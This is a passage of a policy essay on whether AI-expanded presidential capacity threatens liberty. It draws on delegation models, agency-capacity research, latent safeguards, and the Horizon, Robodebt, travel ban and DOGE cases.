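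These results depend heavily on the 0.8, which measures how far the two agree. If the subordinate's choice were worth only 0.4 to the superior, her payoff at the same four levels would be 0.40, 0.46, 0.60 and 0.90, so more attention would help at every step. In this version, extra attention can hurt only if the subordinate's choice is worth more than half as much to the superior as her own choice. A president who thinks an agency is working against the administration therefore has little reason to worry about discouraging it. The payoff is also the superior's, not the public's, so voters lose when officials show less initiative only if they would have liked what the officials found.

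Aghion and Tirole also limit the argument to cases where someone has to discover what to do. When everyone already knows what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or cheating on taxes, closer monitoring makes people behave better. An AI design that checks whether officials are applying a disability rule correctly is mostly doing this kind of monitoring. Their model applies to an official who is trying to work out how to regulate a new chemical.

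### Why a promise not to interfere is hard to believe

A superior might try to get the benefits of ignorance by promising to leave subordinates alone, but once she knows which project she prefers, she has every reason to choose it. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run organisation in their model always gives superiors slightly too many people to supervise, because overload makes the promise believable. They note in a footnote that the superior would do better to commit to playing golf than to overwork, but nobody would believe that commitment.

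The president's limited attention currently serves as this promise. A wetlands specialist can spend two years on a problem, reasonably confident that the White House will never look at the answer. If the White House had a system that could look at everything, the specialist would have to rely on the White House to show restraint. A patient superior who deals with many subordinates can earn a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, but presidents serve for at most eight years, and their staff often for less, which leaves little time to earn one.

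Closer supervision can also reduce what officials tell their superiors. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ greatly from his superior's keeps early information to himself, because it would help her overrule him. A subordinate who trusts her may share more than he would if he were independent. DiNapoli's hub might obtain some of the withheld information by reading documents directly, but officials decide what to put in those documents and would soon learn that the hub was reading them.

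### Control over an agency that can't deliver

These models leave out whether an agency can carry out its instructions. In *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (2025), Nicholas Bednar, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that scholars have paid far too little attention to this. He uses "capacity" for the expertise, experience and teamwork that an agency needs to choose between policies and get them through the required procedures. An agency can have very little capacity even when the president has plenty of bandwidth.

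He combined a survey of federal executives who work on regulations with more than 115 million federal personnel records and more than 5,000 attempts to make rules under three presidents. Agencies differed in capacity more than people usually assume. The executives said that presidents and those acting for them had the most influence over which rules agencies worked on. Yet low-capacity agencies were less likely to finish their rules, even after he accounted for the president's priorities and degree of control. More presidential control made no meaningful difference to whether those agencies finished a rule.

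Bednar concludes that control and capacity are each of little use without the other. His example of missing capacity is the launch of HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website. The agency had too much work and was losing staff, and the launch went badly. Even with perfect information about the website, the White House would still have needed people who could build it.

Political control and agency capacity also work against each other. The agencies with the most capacity are often those best protected from politics, such as the independent commissions. Bednar cites research in which civil servants who lose influence over policy become more likely to leave and less likely to invest in expertise. This resembles Aghion and Tirole's model, except that a discouraged subordinate may also resign. Bednar therefore thinks that a president who insists on complete control may end up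 with less power to change policy.

The evidence for the first part of this argument is better than for the second. Data from thousands of rules reasonably support the claim that weak agencies finish less, although a difficult rule can also make a competent agency look weak. The link between insulation and capacity may exist because independent commissions do different work or attract different applicants, so removing their protection would not necessarily make them weak. *Slaughter* will provide a test, because it removed that protection from many commissions at about the same time.

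A finished rule is also not necessarily one that voters want, and a low-capacity agency fails to deliver popular and unpopular rules alike. Bednar's findings bear most directly on the argument that elections matter less when winners can't keep their promises. They suggest that a president who wanted to keep more promises should often spend the next dollar on the agency's capacity rather than on monitoring it.

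Presidents don't seem to put much effort into making agencies work well. Kagan assumed in 2001 that they had a large stake in an administration that works. Bednar doubts it, because voters rarely notice how well agencies are run. He cites a study in which voters rewarded politicians for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. In surveys, half of federal executives said the White House made little or no effort to ensure their agency had what it needed.

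### The office that reads the rules

The White House also has limited capacity for the regulatory review that Reagan began. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the budget office, reads agencies' draft rules on the president's behalf. Bednar draws on work by the political scientists Alexander Bolton, Rachel Augustine Potter and Sharece Thrower, who studied how the office's capacity affects rulemaking. They conclude that the office gives priority to the president's policy preferences. They also criticise research on political control for concentrating on conflict between political actors and paying less attention to organisational constraints.

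A shortage of reviewers can slow agencies down rather than free them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded superior approves what she has no time to read. But if a rule can't take effect until the office has reviewed it, the overload creates a backlog. Suppose the office can review 500 rules a year and receives 600. After one year 100 rules are waiting, and after three years 300 are. If the president's priorities go first, the delay falls on everything else, including routine updates that nobody opposes. More reviewers, or software that helped them read, would then speed up the agencies as well as strengthen the president.

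Agencies can also make review harder. An agency could submit a very long analysis shortly before a legal deadline, or divide a large rule into several that are each too small to need review. Either tactic would raise *i* in the earlier illustration. AI would help the White House read the long analysis and notice that the small rules belonged together. But it would also help the agency write an even longer analysis, so the balance might not change as much as the White House hoped.

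### If software supplied the expertise

Stephenson's result would still hold if AI could give a president expert analysis without any career staff, because he never assumed that officials were experts. The result depends on whether something with a different position from the president's has a share of the influence. An AI system could meet that condition, but not if it were trained to copy the president, however expert it was. If a system trained on the statutes and the evidence had no bias and a variance of 0.5, the best *i* in the illustration would be about 0.89, and the loss would fall to 0.44. A majority would want to protect such a system from the president even more than it wants to protect today's officials.

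Aghion and Tirole's objection would mostly disappear, because software doesn't investigate less after being overruled. If the subordinate in the simplified version always made a full effort, the superior's payoff at *E* = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 would be 0.84, 0.90 and 0.98, and more attention would always help. The objection would still apply to the people who collect the facts. An inspector whose reports the White House system routinely overrides has less reason to investigate thoroughly.

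Bednar's findings would still hold in part. Software could plausibly do much of the drafting and reply to public comments, which would help agencies that are short of people. It would be less able to replace what officials learn from experience. Bednar quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that officials develop a sense of which evidence is reliable and of other things that "are not to be found in manuals or regulations". Software might learn some of this from old case files, if officials had recorded their reasons. But the files would stop reflecting new experience once the officials had gone.

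The tension between control and expertise would weaken most, because software can't resign the way staff do when they lose influence. A president who tightens control now risks losing the people needed to carry out the president's own policies, so even a selfish president has some reason to hold back. Voters benefit from that restraint for a different reason, which Stephenson gives, and they would still want it once the president no longer needed the staff.

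## How could a leader's inattention protect liberty?

A president who can follow only a few dozen issues has no time for most people, which may be one reason most people have little to fear from presidents. This kind of protection is a latent safeguard, meaning that nobody enacted it and it exists only because some action is expensive or difficult. Stephenson wanted to limit presidents' control over officials to keep policy closer to what the majority wants. The argument from liberty is instead about what a government can do to one person, and it applies even when the majority approves.

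### Rulers who could not reach the details

In *Democracy in America*, the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville observed that the Roman emperors had immense and unchecked power, and often used it to take people's property or lives. But no ruler of the time had the information or administrative machinery to supervise a whole empire. Most provinces ran their own affairs, and the details of daily life lay largely beyond the emperor's control. Tocqueville wrote that the emperors' tyranny was "extremely onerous to the few, but it did not reach the greater number".

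Tocqueville saw something similar in the United States of the 1830s, with the majority in the emperor's place. In a chapter reprinted on the website Owl Eyes, he distinguishes centralised government, which settles a country's general policy, from centralised administration, which carries that policy into the details. America had a centralised government but almost no centralised administration. He thought the majority often had the tastes of a despot but lacked the tools. It depended on agents to carry out its decisions, but often didn't control them and couldn't constantly direct them. He called the townships and counties "concealed break-waters" because even an oppressive law had to pass through them before it affected anyone.

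This safeguard worked against voters, because the townships slowed down what a majority had decided, much as supporters of presidential control say the bureaucracy does now. The townships could also leave people unprotected from a local majority. In the American South, independence from Washington helped white people maintain slavery and, later, segregation.

A leader's lack of time also gives little protection from general rules, since one decision can change a rule that applies to millions of people. The federal government already regulates wetlands and food labels across the country, although no president knows much about either. Lack of time mostly protects people from decisions aimed at them individually.

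Tocqueville thought a democratic government should be active and powerful, and he looked for ways to stop it from abusing its strength, such as elected local officials, private associations, a free press and courts. He expected future governments to reach much further into private life than any emperor had, though more gently. He worried most about control over small matters because, he wrote, obedience in minor affairs affects everyone daily and gradually wears down their will, while obedience on a few great occasions burdens only a few people. If he was right, a preference model that settled thousands of small questions according to one person's preferences could damage liberty even under a kind and well-meaning president.

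### Friction by design and friction by accident

In *Myers v. United States*, the US Supreme Court upheld a president's dismissal of a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Justice Louis Brandeis (1926) argued in a famous dissent that the framers had separated the powers of government "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power", and that they expected friction among the three branches to save the people from autocracy.

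Brandeis was defending friction that the framers had created on purpose. Nobody designed the shortage of hours in a president's day, so his argument doesn't show that the shortage is valuable. But he connected the two kinds of limit elsewhere in his dissent, where he pointed out that a president can't fully carry out a law if Congress refuses to create the necessary offices or pay for them. In his view, a president who does his best with the means Congress provides has done his whole duty.

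Congress chooses some of the limits on executive capacity. If enforcing a law takes 2,000 people, Congress can control how vigorously the president enforces it by deciding how many of them to pay. AI could weaken that control. Rozenshtein says that in Project Maven, a military programme for analysing video, 20 people using AI now do work that once took 2,000. A president who needs a hundredth of the staff needs less money from Congress for salaries, though the software also costs money.

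Harry Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, explains how people come to depend on barriers that nobody designed. Some barriers, such as a landowner's fence, are built to keep others out, but others are by-products of the technology of the time, which Surden calls latent structural constraints. In one of his examples, such a constraint protected the Social Security numbers and financial details in public court files. Anyone could read them, but only by going to the records office, asking a clerk for the files and searching through thousands of pages. Few people did this often, so lawmakers had little reason to forbid it. Once searchable court records went online, the protection disappeared. Surden compares such a change, which nobody decided to make, to the repeal of a privacy law.

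He argues that lawmakers easily overlook such a protection while it works, and that it can disappear quickly when a new technology makes the action cheap. The lack of a law against something therefore doesn't show that anyone chose to allow it. In another of his examples, cost alone was enough in 2007 to stop people from secretly sequencing someone else's DNA to look for disease risks. Companies now sell sequencing to consumers.

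Justice Samuel Alito applied the idea to the police in *United States v. Jones* (2012), which concerned a GPS tracker on a suspect's car. He wrote in a concurring opinion that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical rather than constitutional or statutory. Following a car for four weeks would once have taken a large team, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case. The Court later put a legal limit on another cheap form of tracking in *Carpenter v. United States*, which concerned mobile phone records.

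States have reasons to remove such barriers. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* notes that censuses, standardised identities and land surveys have helped governments carry out their policies, but that governments that can see too much may lose legitimacy and provoke resistance. It says constitutional democracies responded by protecting privacy in certain areas.

Surden also accepts that practical obstacles block harmless and useful actions along with harmful ones. The trouble of searching paper files stopped identity thieves, but also researchers who wanted to know whether judges sentenced people fairly. Similarly, a president too busy to persecute an obscure critic is also too busy to find out why a veteran's claim has waited two years. People harmed by official mistakes, as in Britain's Horizon scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, may badly need a minister to look into their cases.

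### Cost, delay and people who object

Supporters of strong presidential control usually treat friction inside the bureaucracy as a defect, but Rozenshtein asks whether it might be "a feature, not a bug". He suggests that slack, professional independence and expert dissent may be what protects Americans from tyranny. He raises this only as a question and does not test it. Separating the kinds of friction makes the idea easier to judge, because AI would not affect them all equally.

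Pursuing someone takes effort. Suppose an administration wants to find some offence committed by each of 500 prominent critics, and each search takes 100 hours. The project would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 investigators. That is a small number for a government with two million civilian employees, so the effort required gives prominent critics very little protection. Searching for offences by a million ordinary people would take 50,000 investigators a year, which is much harder to arrange. If AI cut each search to one hour, 500 investigators could cover the million in a year.

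Delay also protects people by giving courts and journalists time to act. Tocqueville valued formal procedures because they slow down the strong and give the weak time to look around. Suppose an agency wants to cancel 10,000 visas, and a judge needs three days to rule on an emergency request to stop it. If staff can cancel 100 a day, 300 people will have lost their visas before the ruling. If software cancels all 10,000 in an afternoon, the ruling will come too late to prevent any of the cancellations.

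The judge could still order the agency to restore the visas. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a remedy is harder to obtain after the event, especially from the federal government, and may be inadequate. Someone who lost a job along with the visa may not get the job back. This problem is most serious for actions that software can complete by itself, such as cancelling a permit or freezing an account, and less serious for deportation, which still takes guards and an aircraft.

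AI can remove delay without giving the leader any more control. Rozenshtein imagines a cyberattack in which American software retaliates by disabling a foreign military's networks within about three minutes, and the president learns about it afterward, over breakfast.

An order also has to pass through people who may object. O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons why officials might refuse an unlawful order. The law protects them from punishment at work for refusing to break it, a later president might prosecute them for obeying, and they have moral and political commitments. An AI system would have none of these reasons to refuse unless someone built in a substitute.

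The number of people matters as well as their character. Suppose each official who learns of an unlawful plan has a 5 per cent chance of refusing to take part or telling a journalist, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ, where *n* is the number of officials

| Officials who must take part | Chance that at least one refuses or tells |
|---|---|
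| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

A plan that once needed 50 people would be much safer for the leader if software reduced the number to two. The chance that someone resists is probably lower than it would be if officials decided independently, because leaders choose people they trust and each official watches what the others do. Even so, a larger group should be riskier for the leader than a smaller one.

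O'Keefe and colleagues list scandals that came to light because employees or officers spoke up, including the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. These cases show that officials sometimes expose abuses, but not how often, because nobody can count the scandals that stayed secret. In these cases, other people had carried out the acts before anyone exposed them, so involving humans did more to reveal the abuse than to stop it.

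AI could also help a leader find likely objectors in advance. In 2025 DOGE asked federal employees to describe what they had accomplished that week. Rozenshtein said in his lecture that DOGE used AI to judge from the replies whether each person's work was essential, and that the same technology could look for disloyalty or dissent. He was more cautious when speaking with Goldsmith, saying he relied on public reporting and didn't know how far DOGE had got.

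An official can use the same methods to resist a lawful order that most voters support. The table would apply equally to a popular reform if 5 per cent of officials disliked it enough to obstruct it, so the protection also makes government less responsive to voters. This loss is smaller where officials can only expose a plan or send it to a court, because somebody else then decides whether it goes ahead.

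### The power to reach anyone

If liberty means freedom from interference, a leader who is too busy to interfere makes people freer. The philosopher Philip Pettit instead thinks people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. He calls this domination. A slave whose master is kind or always away is still a slave, because the master could interfere at any time.

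A busy leader resembles the absent master. Limited capacity reduces how many people the leader can pursue, but the leader still chooses which ones. If a country of ten million has 500 prominent critics, a leader who can pursue only 1,000 people can still pursue all 500.

| | Average risk | A prominent critic's risk | Anyone else's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets, chosen at random | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
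| 1,000 targets, critics first and the rest at random | 1 in 10,000 | Certain | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 100,000 targets, critics first and the rest at random | 1 in 100 | Certain | About 1 in 100 |

The average risk is the same in the first two rows, but the critics' position is very different. The limit of 1,000 does not protect them. If the leader's reach grows a hundredfold, the critics' risk stays the same, while everyone else's becomes about 200 times greater. The latent safeguard therefore mainly protects people whom the leader has no particular reason to pursue.

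Critics still benefit from other people's safety. A journalist needs sources, and an opposition party needs donors and volunteers, most of them obscure. A leader who can reach only 1,000 people might ruin the journalist but never reach the sources, so another journalist could take up the story, while a leader who can reach 100,000 might get to all of them. But if the government punishes a few people publicly, fear may keep many others quiet, even though their own risk is only 1 in 20,000.

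By Pettit's standard, all ten million people are exposed in every row of the table, because the leader could put any of them on the list. A limit would remove someone's exposure only if it made that person impossible to reach.

That is a good reason not to call a busy leader's subjects free, but the limit on the leader's attention still has value. Most people would much rather face a risk of 1 in 20,000 than 1 in 100, and it would be odd for an account of liberty to treat the two as equal. Pursuing a personal grudge also takes attention that could have gone to a more dangerous opponent. But the leader decides whether the grudge is worth it, and the person pursued has no say and no one to appeal to.

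When a leader ignores officials, those officials can dominate people. If no superior reviews a permit clerk's work, the clerk may have largely unchecked power over applicants. A leader who could see that work might reduce the clerk's power while increasing their own. On Pettit's account, this change would make applicants freer only if something checked the leader better than anything had checked the clerk.

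### When the government can punish every violation

The best reply to the latent-safeguard argument is that patchy enforcement is itself arbitrary. Two people may overstay their visas by the same number of days, and the government may deport one of them because an officer happened to stop his car, without anyone having chosen that outcome for a reason they could explain to him.

Rozenshtein imagines a system at the Department of Homeland Security that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically generates an enforcement action against each of them. Such a system could treat identical violations identically, which is roughly what the constitutional guarantee of equal protection requires, and it might make fewer mistakes than people do. He accepts that it could be "more consistent, more accurate, and more just" than enforcement by people.

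He adds that a president might claim a duty to do this. The Constitution tells the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and a government with enough AI could no longer cite a lack of resources as an excuse. Full enforcement might even improve the law, because influential people rarely complain about a foolish rule that officials never apply to them, but might get it repealed if it were enforced against them.

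His main answer to the case for consistency concerns penalties. Congress set harsh ones on the assumption that prosecutors would concentrate on serious cases and mostly ignore minor ones. As with the disobedient official's expected loss, the average cost of breaking a law depends on the chance of being caught as well as on the penalty. For a $1,000 fine:

- At 5 per cent detection, a violation costs $50 on average.
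- At full detection, it costs $1,000.

The law would then be 20 times as severe as before, although nobody had amended it. Total fines might rise less than that, because people would break the rule less often. Someone who saves $200 by breaking it has a reason to do so when the average cost is $50, but not when it is $1,000. Violations would fall little for rules that people break by accident or don't know about.

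Congress could cut the fine to $50 when detection becomes complete. The average fine per violation would stay the same, but all 100 of every 100 violators would pay $50, instead of five paying $1,000 each. This seems fairer, and supporters of consistent enforcement have a good case when lawmakers adjust the penalties. But Congress would have to revise a great many laws, and a president who liked the higher penalties could veto the changes. Until the changes became law, every violator would face the old penalties.

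Some penalties are also hard to scale down. Deportation, for example, can't be partial, so Congress would have to choose a different penalty or say which visa overstays are exempt, and both are harder than changing a number.

The case for consistency also assumes that the government would act on every violation it detected, but a president might prefer not to. Suppose software finds minor violations by three million people and the government prosecutes 1,000 of them. The president would have far more choice of targets than a predecessor who knew of only 1,000 violations and prosecuted them all. He or she could spare supporters and prosecute critics, all of whom would really have broken a rule. Complete detection with selective punishment is therefore more dangerous than either patchy detection or full enforcement, because the president can choose whom to punish without having to search for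 an offence.

A duty to prosecute everyone would remove the choice of whom to prosecute, and with it the ability to show mercy. Rozenshtein thinks discretion helps prevent tyranny because it lets officials consider context. For example, a visitor may have overstayed because she was in hospital. Programmers could write an exception for hospital patients, and perhaps for most other common reasons, but someone would still need the authority to excuse people whose reasons nobody had foreseen. If only the president had that authority, those people would depend on the president's goodwill.

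### An elected president who obeys the law

Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that someone who cared only about results over one four-year term might welcome an AI-empowered president. He compared this to liking a dictatorship because the present dictator is good, when the next one may not be. Goldsmith asked why he called it dictatorship, since the president is elected. If the AI is also constrained by law, Goldsmith said, the real disagreement seemed to be about the unitary executive, the theory that the president must control all executive power.

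Rozenshtein answered that much depended on the words "constrained by law." Researchers have proposed law-following AI, which would refuse unlawful actions much as a chatbot refuses certain requests. He thinks that the idea makes sense but that nobody is sure how to build it. It is also unclear how far the Constitution lets Congress regulate the president's systems and whether Congress would have the will to. Beyond that, he said, the argument depends on one's view of the unitary executive and of democracy.

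Goldsmith is right that "dictator" is a poor word for a president who obeys court orders and leaves office after losing an election. "Arbitrary rule" describes the danger better, and law-following software would not prevent it where the law is loose. Under a statute like Northern Ireland's internment law, the software could comply perfectly and still detain anyone the president suspected. On disability claims, where the rules are detailed, the same software would leave the president much less to decide. The answer to Goldsmith's question therefore depends on which power the president is using.

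Elections also help, though Tocqueville doubted that they were enough. He feared a system in which people leave their dependence "just long enough to select their master" and then return to it. He still thought an elected government far preferable to one that answered to nobody, and said that representation reduces the evil of extreme centralisation without removing it. How much it helps depends on whether the opposition can compete. If the 500 critics in the earlier example include the main opposition politicians and the journalists who cover the government, the leader's ability to reach them all weakens the election as a restraint.

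Software that checked each prosecution separately might approve all 500, because each critic had broken some rule. To find the abuse, it would have to compare the critics with people who had done the same things but whom the government had not prosecuted. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI requires fundamentally rethinking the law on selective and vindictive prosecution. Any such law would do little for the critics unless someone outside the president's control could see that comparison and act on it.

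## What do actual cases of inattention and of expanded capacity show?

Four cases from Britain, Australia and the United States show what happened when leaders paid little attention to part of the government or when officials became able to act against far more people than before. In each case, it is useful to ask which limit applied or no longer did, who actually made the decisions, whom they helped or harmed, and what stopped them.

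### Horizon

From 1999 the British Post Office, which the government owns, kept its branches' accounts on a computer system called Horizon that sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office made sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, repay these supposed shortfalls, and it took many of them to court itself. About 1,000 faced wrongful prosecution, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*.

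In July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of the final report of the public inquiry into the Post Office scandal. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that he was satisfied that senior employees, and some less senior ones, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. BBC News' *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal and that at least 59 had contemplated suicide.

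The Post Office's managers and lawyers decided whom to prosecute, and ministers stayed out of it. In May 2010 Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster who was organising the others, asked to meet Ed Davey, the new minister for postal affairs. Davey refused, writing that a meeting would serve no useful purpose. He did meet Bates that October and passed on his concerns to the Post Office, which assured him that the system was sound. Lack of time might explain the refusal, but not what happened after the meeting. By then Davey had given the matter some attention, but he was relying on the organisation he was asking about, much as the Tang emperors relied on their eunuchs.

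Successive governments had also deliberately kept the company at arm's length so that it could run as a business. This insulated it from ministers, and in most criminal cases people are glad that ministers don't choose whom to prosecute.

A minister could not have checked the cases one by one, because 1,000 files at five hours each would have taken 5,000 hours, well over the 3,000 in the earlier illustration of a leader's year. But a minister could have read a chart of prosecutions by year in five minutes, and might then have asked why so many sub-postmasters had apparently started stealing after the new Horizon software arrived. The Post Office could have replied that Horizon was revealing thefts that paper accounts had missed. To judge that reply, the minister would have needed an engineer who didn't work for the Post Office or its supplier. More executive attention would therefore have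 helped only if it came with an independent source of information.

It is too early to say how much blame ministers deserve. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists government oversight separately from human impact and compensation, which the first volume covers. In July 2026 the inquiry's website still announced only that volume.

Outsiders stopped the prosecutions. Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired independent accountants, who in 2013 reported faults in Horizon. The Post Office brought few cases after that. Bates and more than 500 others then sued, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that errors in the system had caused false shortfalls.

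Clearing people's names took longer. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *The Overturned Conviction Scheme* reports that, when the first volume came out, 111 people whose convictions the courts had quashed had claimed compensation under the scheme for them. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions at once by statute in 2024. Scotland passed its own law, and by February 2026 officials there had assessed 100 cases and identified 64 quashed convictions, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation*.

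According to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026), more than 13,300 claimants had received about £1,666 million by the end of July 2026, an average of roughly £125,000 each. Claimants far outnumber the people prosecuted, because many who repaid false shortfalls never went to court.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed a limit on how many people officials could pursue. The Department of Human Services developed it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, and the Minister for Social Services proposed it in the 2015 budget, according to the summary published with the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's report.

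The scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink, with tax office records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year, so the software divided the annual figure evenly across fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software would assign her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she claimed benefits, and calculate that she owed money. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but they have less need to claim benefits.

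Staff had previously treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to investigate, but under Robodebt the person had to prove the software wrong. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the aim was to carry out as many "compliance interventions" in a week as the department usually managed in a year. By Christmas 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. If that rate met the aim, the old rate was about 20,000 a year, or fewer than 400 a week. These figures count notices and reviews, not all of which led to a debt.

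The department's ability to correct mistakes did not keep pace with the number of notices it sent. If half of the people who received a notice had needed an hour of an official's time, 20,000 notices a week would have created 10,000 hours of work, enough for about 270 full-time staff. For certain periods the letters did not include a phone number, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, and the department hired short-term staff who lacked the expertise to deal with the enquiries. The scheme greatly increased the department's capacity to act but left it less able to learn whether it was acting correctly.

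Ministers knew about Robodebt and wanted it. For almost five years they "dismissed or ignored" concerns from victims, public servants and lawyers, according to *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia. The statement came from the ministers' political opponents, who had since won office, but the Commission also criticised politicians' language about welfare. Information Age reports that the Commission found minuscule fraud in the system, though ministers' remarks over the years had given a different impression, and called such rhetoric "easy populism".

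If the rhetoric was popular, Robodebt may have been responsive in the narrow sense that a majority liked the idea. The governing coalition won elections in 2016 and 2019 while the scheme was running. Elections helped later, since Labor promised a Royal Commission before it won in 2022, but the scheme had ended two years earlier.

Legal challenges ended Robodebt, but slowly. From 2017 some members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against those rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped one person and few others heard of it. In late 2019 the government conceded in a Federal Court test case that the debt at issue was unlawful, and the scheme ended in 2020. The Royal Commission later found that Robodebt produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social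 Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

Counts of Robodebt's victims and debts vary. The prime minister's statement refers to more than 500,000 victims, while Field, in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, counts more than 400,000 debts, most of which the government has cancelled or repaid. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court gave more exact figures when he approved a class action settlement in 2021. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each on average.

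The government agreed to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, after lawyers used the Commission's evidence to reopen the case. The Commission had made 57 recommendations and, in a sealed chapter, recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

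### The travel ban of January 2017

A week after taking office in 2017, President Trump signed an order that barred citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States for 90 days and stopped refugee admissions for 120. The next day, the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes (2017) argued in *Malevolence Tempered by Incompetence* that bad drafting was the main limit on the order's harm. He thought the order was deliberately cruel, but written so carelessly that opponents would easily find grounds to challenge it.

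Wittes drew on press reports of how the White House had prepared the order. NBC reported that the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, State and Defense had not reviewed it. The agencies that had to enforce it got a phone briefing while Trump was signing it. That night, Homeland Security lawyers concluded that it did not apply to green card holders, who may live in the United States permanently. Before morning, the president's inner circle, led by Stephen Miller and Steve Bannon, overruled the lawyers and said green card holders could enter only case by case.

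The text also had problems. It banned "entry", a term that Wittes believed had lost its meaning in the main immigration statute in 1996. It appeared to shut out hundreds of thousands of British and Canadian citizens who also held one of the seven nationalities, including a British member of Parliament. Nobody seemed to know whether people could still apply for asylum.

Within about a day, one federal judge had stopped the deportation of people held at airports, and another had protected green card holders at an airport in Virginia. The following week, a judge in Seattle suspended most of the ban nationwide. On appeal, the government argued that green card holders were now exempt because the White House counsel had said so. The appeal court replied that the counsel had no power to change a president's order, and it left the ban suspended. The White House had lost an argument about green card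 holders, an issue its own department's lawyers had tried to settle on the first night.

Better preparation alone did not immediately save the policy. Trump had signed the first order in front of reporters at the Pentagon. *Trump's Revised Refugee and Visa Order* (Wittes, 2017) notes that the signing of its replacement on 6 March was much more subdued. The new version exempted green card holders and dropped Iraq from the list, but judges blocked it too, partly because Trump had called for a ban on Muslims during his campaign.

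In September 2017, Trump issued a third version of the travel ban, after agencies had reviewed the security information that other countries supplied. The US Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four in *Trump v. Hawaii* in June 2018, and the majority relied on that review as evidence of a genuine security purpose. Careful preparation had produced a ban that was more lawful but, unlike the earlier versions, had no end date.

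Wittes had expected something like this, writing that much of what the White House wanted was within the president's lawful authority and that any benefit from the incompetence might not last. The benefit lasted until December 2017, when the Supreme Court let the third version of the ban take full effect while the case continued. For about ten months, many people could travel who otherwise could not have. Supporters of the ban can describe the same months as a delay in carrying out a promise a candidate had won on.

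The government employed plenty of immigration lawyers, but a few people in the White House chose not to ask them about the first order, so a shortage of capacity was not to blame. A suspicious White House has reason not to ask, since officials may leak a draft or argue against it. An AI system for legal analysis, like one of the agents in DiNapoli's design, would probably have caught the undefined term without leaking the draft or arguing against it. It would have made the first order harder to challenge, and it might have spared the green card holders.

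Incompetence can also make a harmful policy worse. Eighteen months later, the administration separated migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border. Cordero and her co-authors compared the two policies, described this one as malevolence made worse by incompetence, and said inexperience was no longer an excuse. The agencies had no reliable shared record of which child belonged to which parent, so they struggled to reunite families after a court ordered them to.

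### What did you do last week?

On 22 February 2025, federal employees received an email asking for about five bullet points on what they had accomplished in the past week. Elon Musk, the public face of DOGE, wrote on social media that he would treat silence as a resignation, though the email contained no such threat. Several departments, including Defense and State, told their staff not to reply for the moment, and within two days the personnel office told agencies that answering was voluntary. It dropped the exercise that August.

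If two million people had each replied, reading the replies at one minute each would have taken more than 33,000 hours, about 11 of the 3,000-hour years in the earlier illustration. No leader could have read them all, so the emails made sense either as a way to gather material for software or as a test of obedience. The emails are documented, but it is less certain that DOGE used AI to judge the replies, a claim Rozenshtein took from public reporting. NBC News cited unnamed sources in reporting a plan to do so, while Musk described the exercise as a check that employees had a pulse and could answer an email.

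Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search the social media accounts of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas. At a trial that summer over the arrest of pro-Palestinian academics and students, a Homeland Security official described a less advanced method, in which analysts worked through about 5,000 names, most of them from a private website. The judge ruled in September that the government had violated First Amendment free speech rights. The testimony shows that a government can search for critics without much AI. It does not disprove the Axios report, because the two may concern different programmes.

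The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE had built an AI tool to examine about 200,000 federal regulations, with the aim of abolishing half. The White House replied that it had not approved any single plan. Finding rules to abolish is quicker than repealing them, because an agency usually has to give notice, take comments and explain its decision before it repeals a rule.

### Fourteen hundred grants

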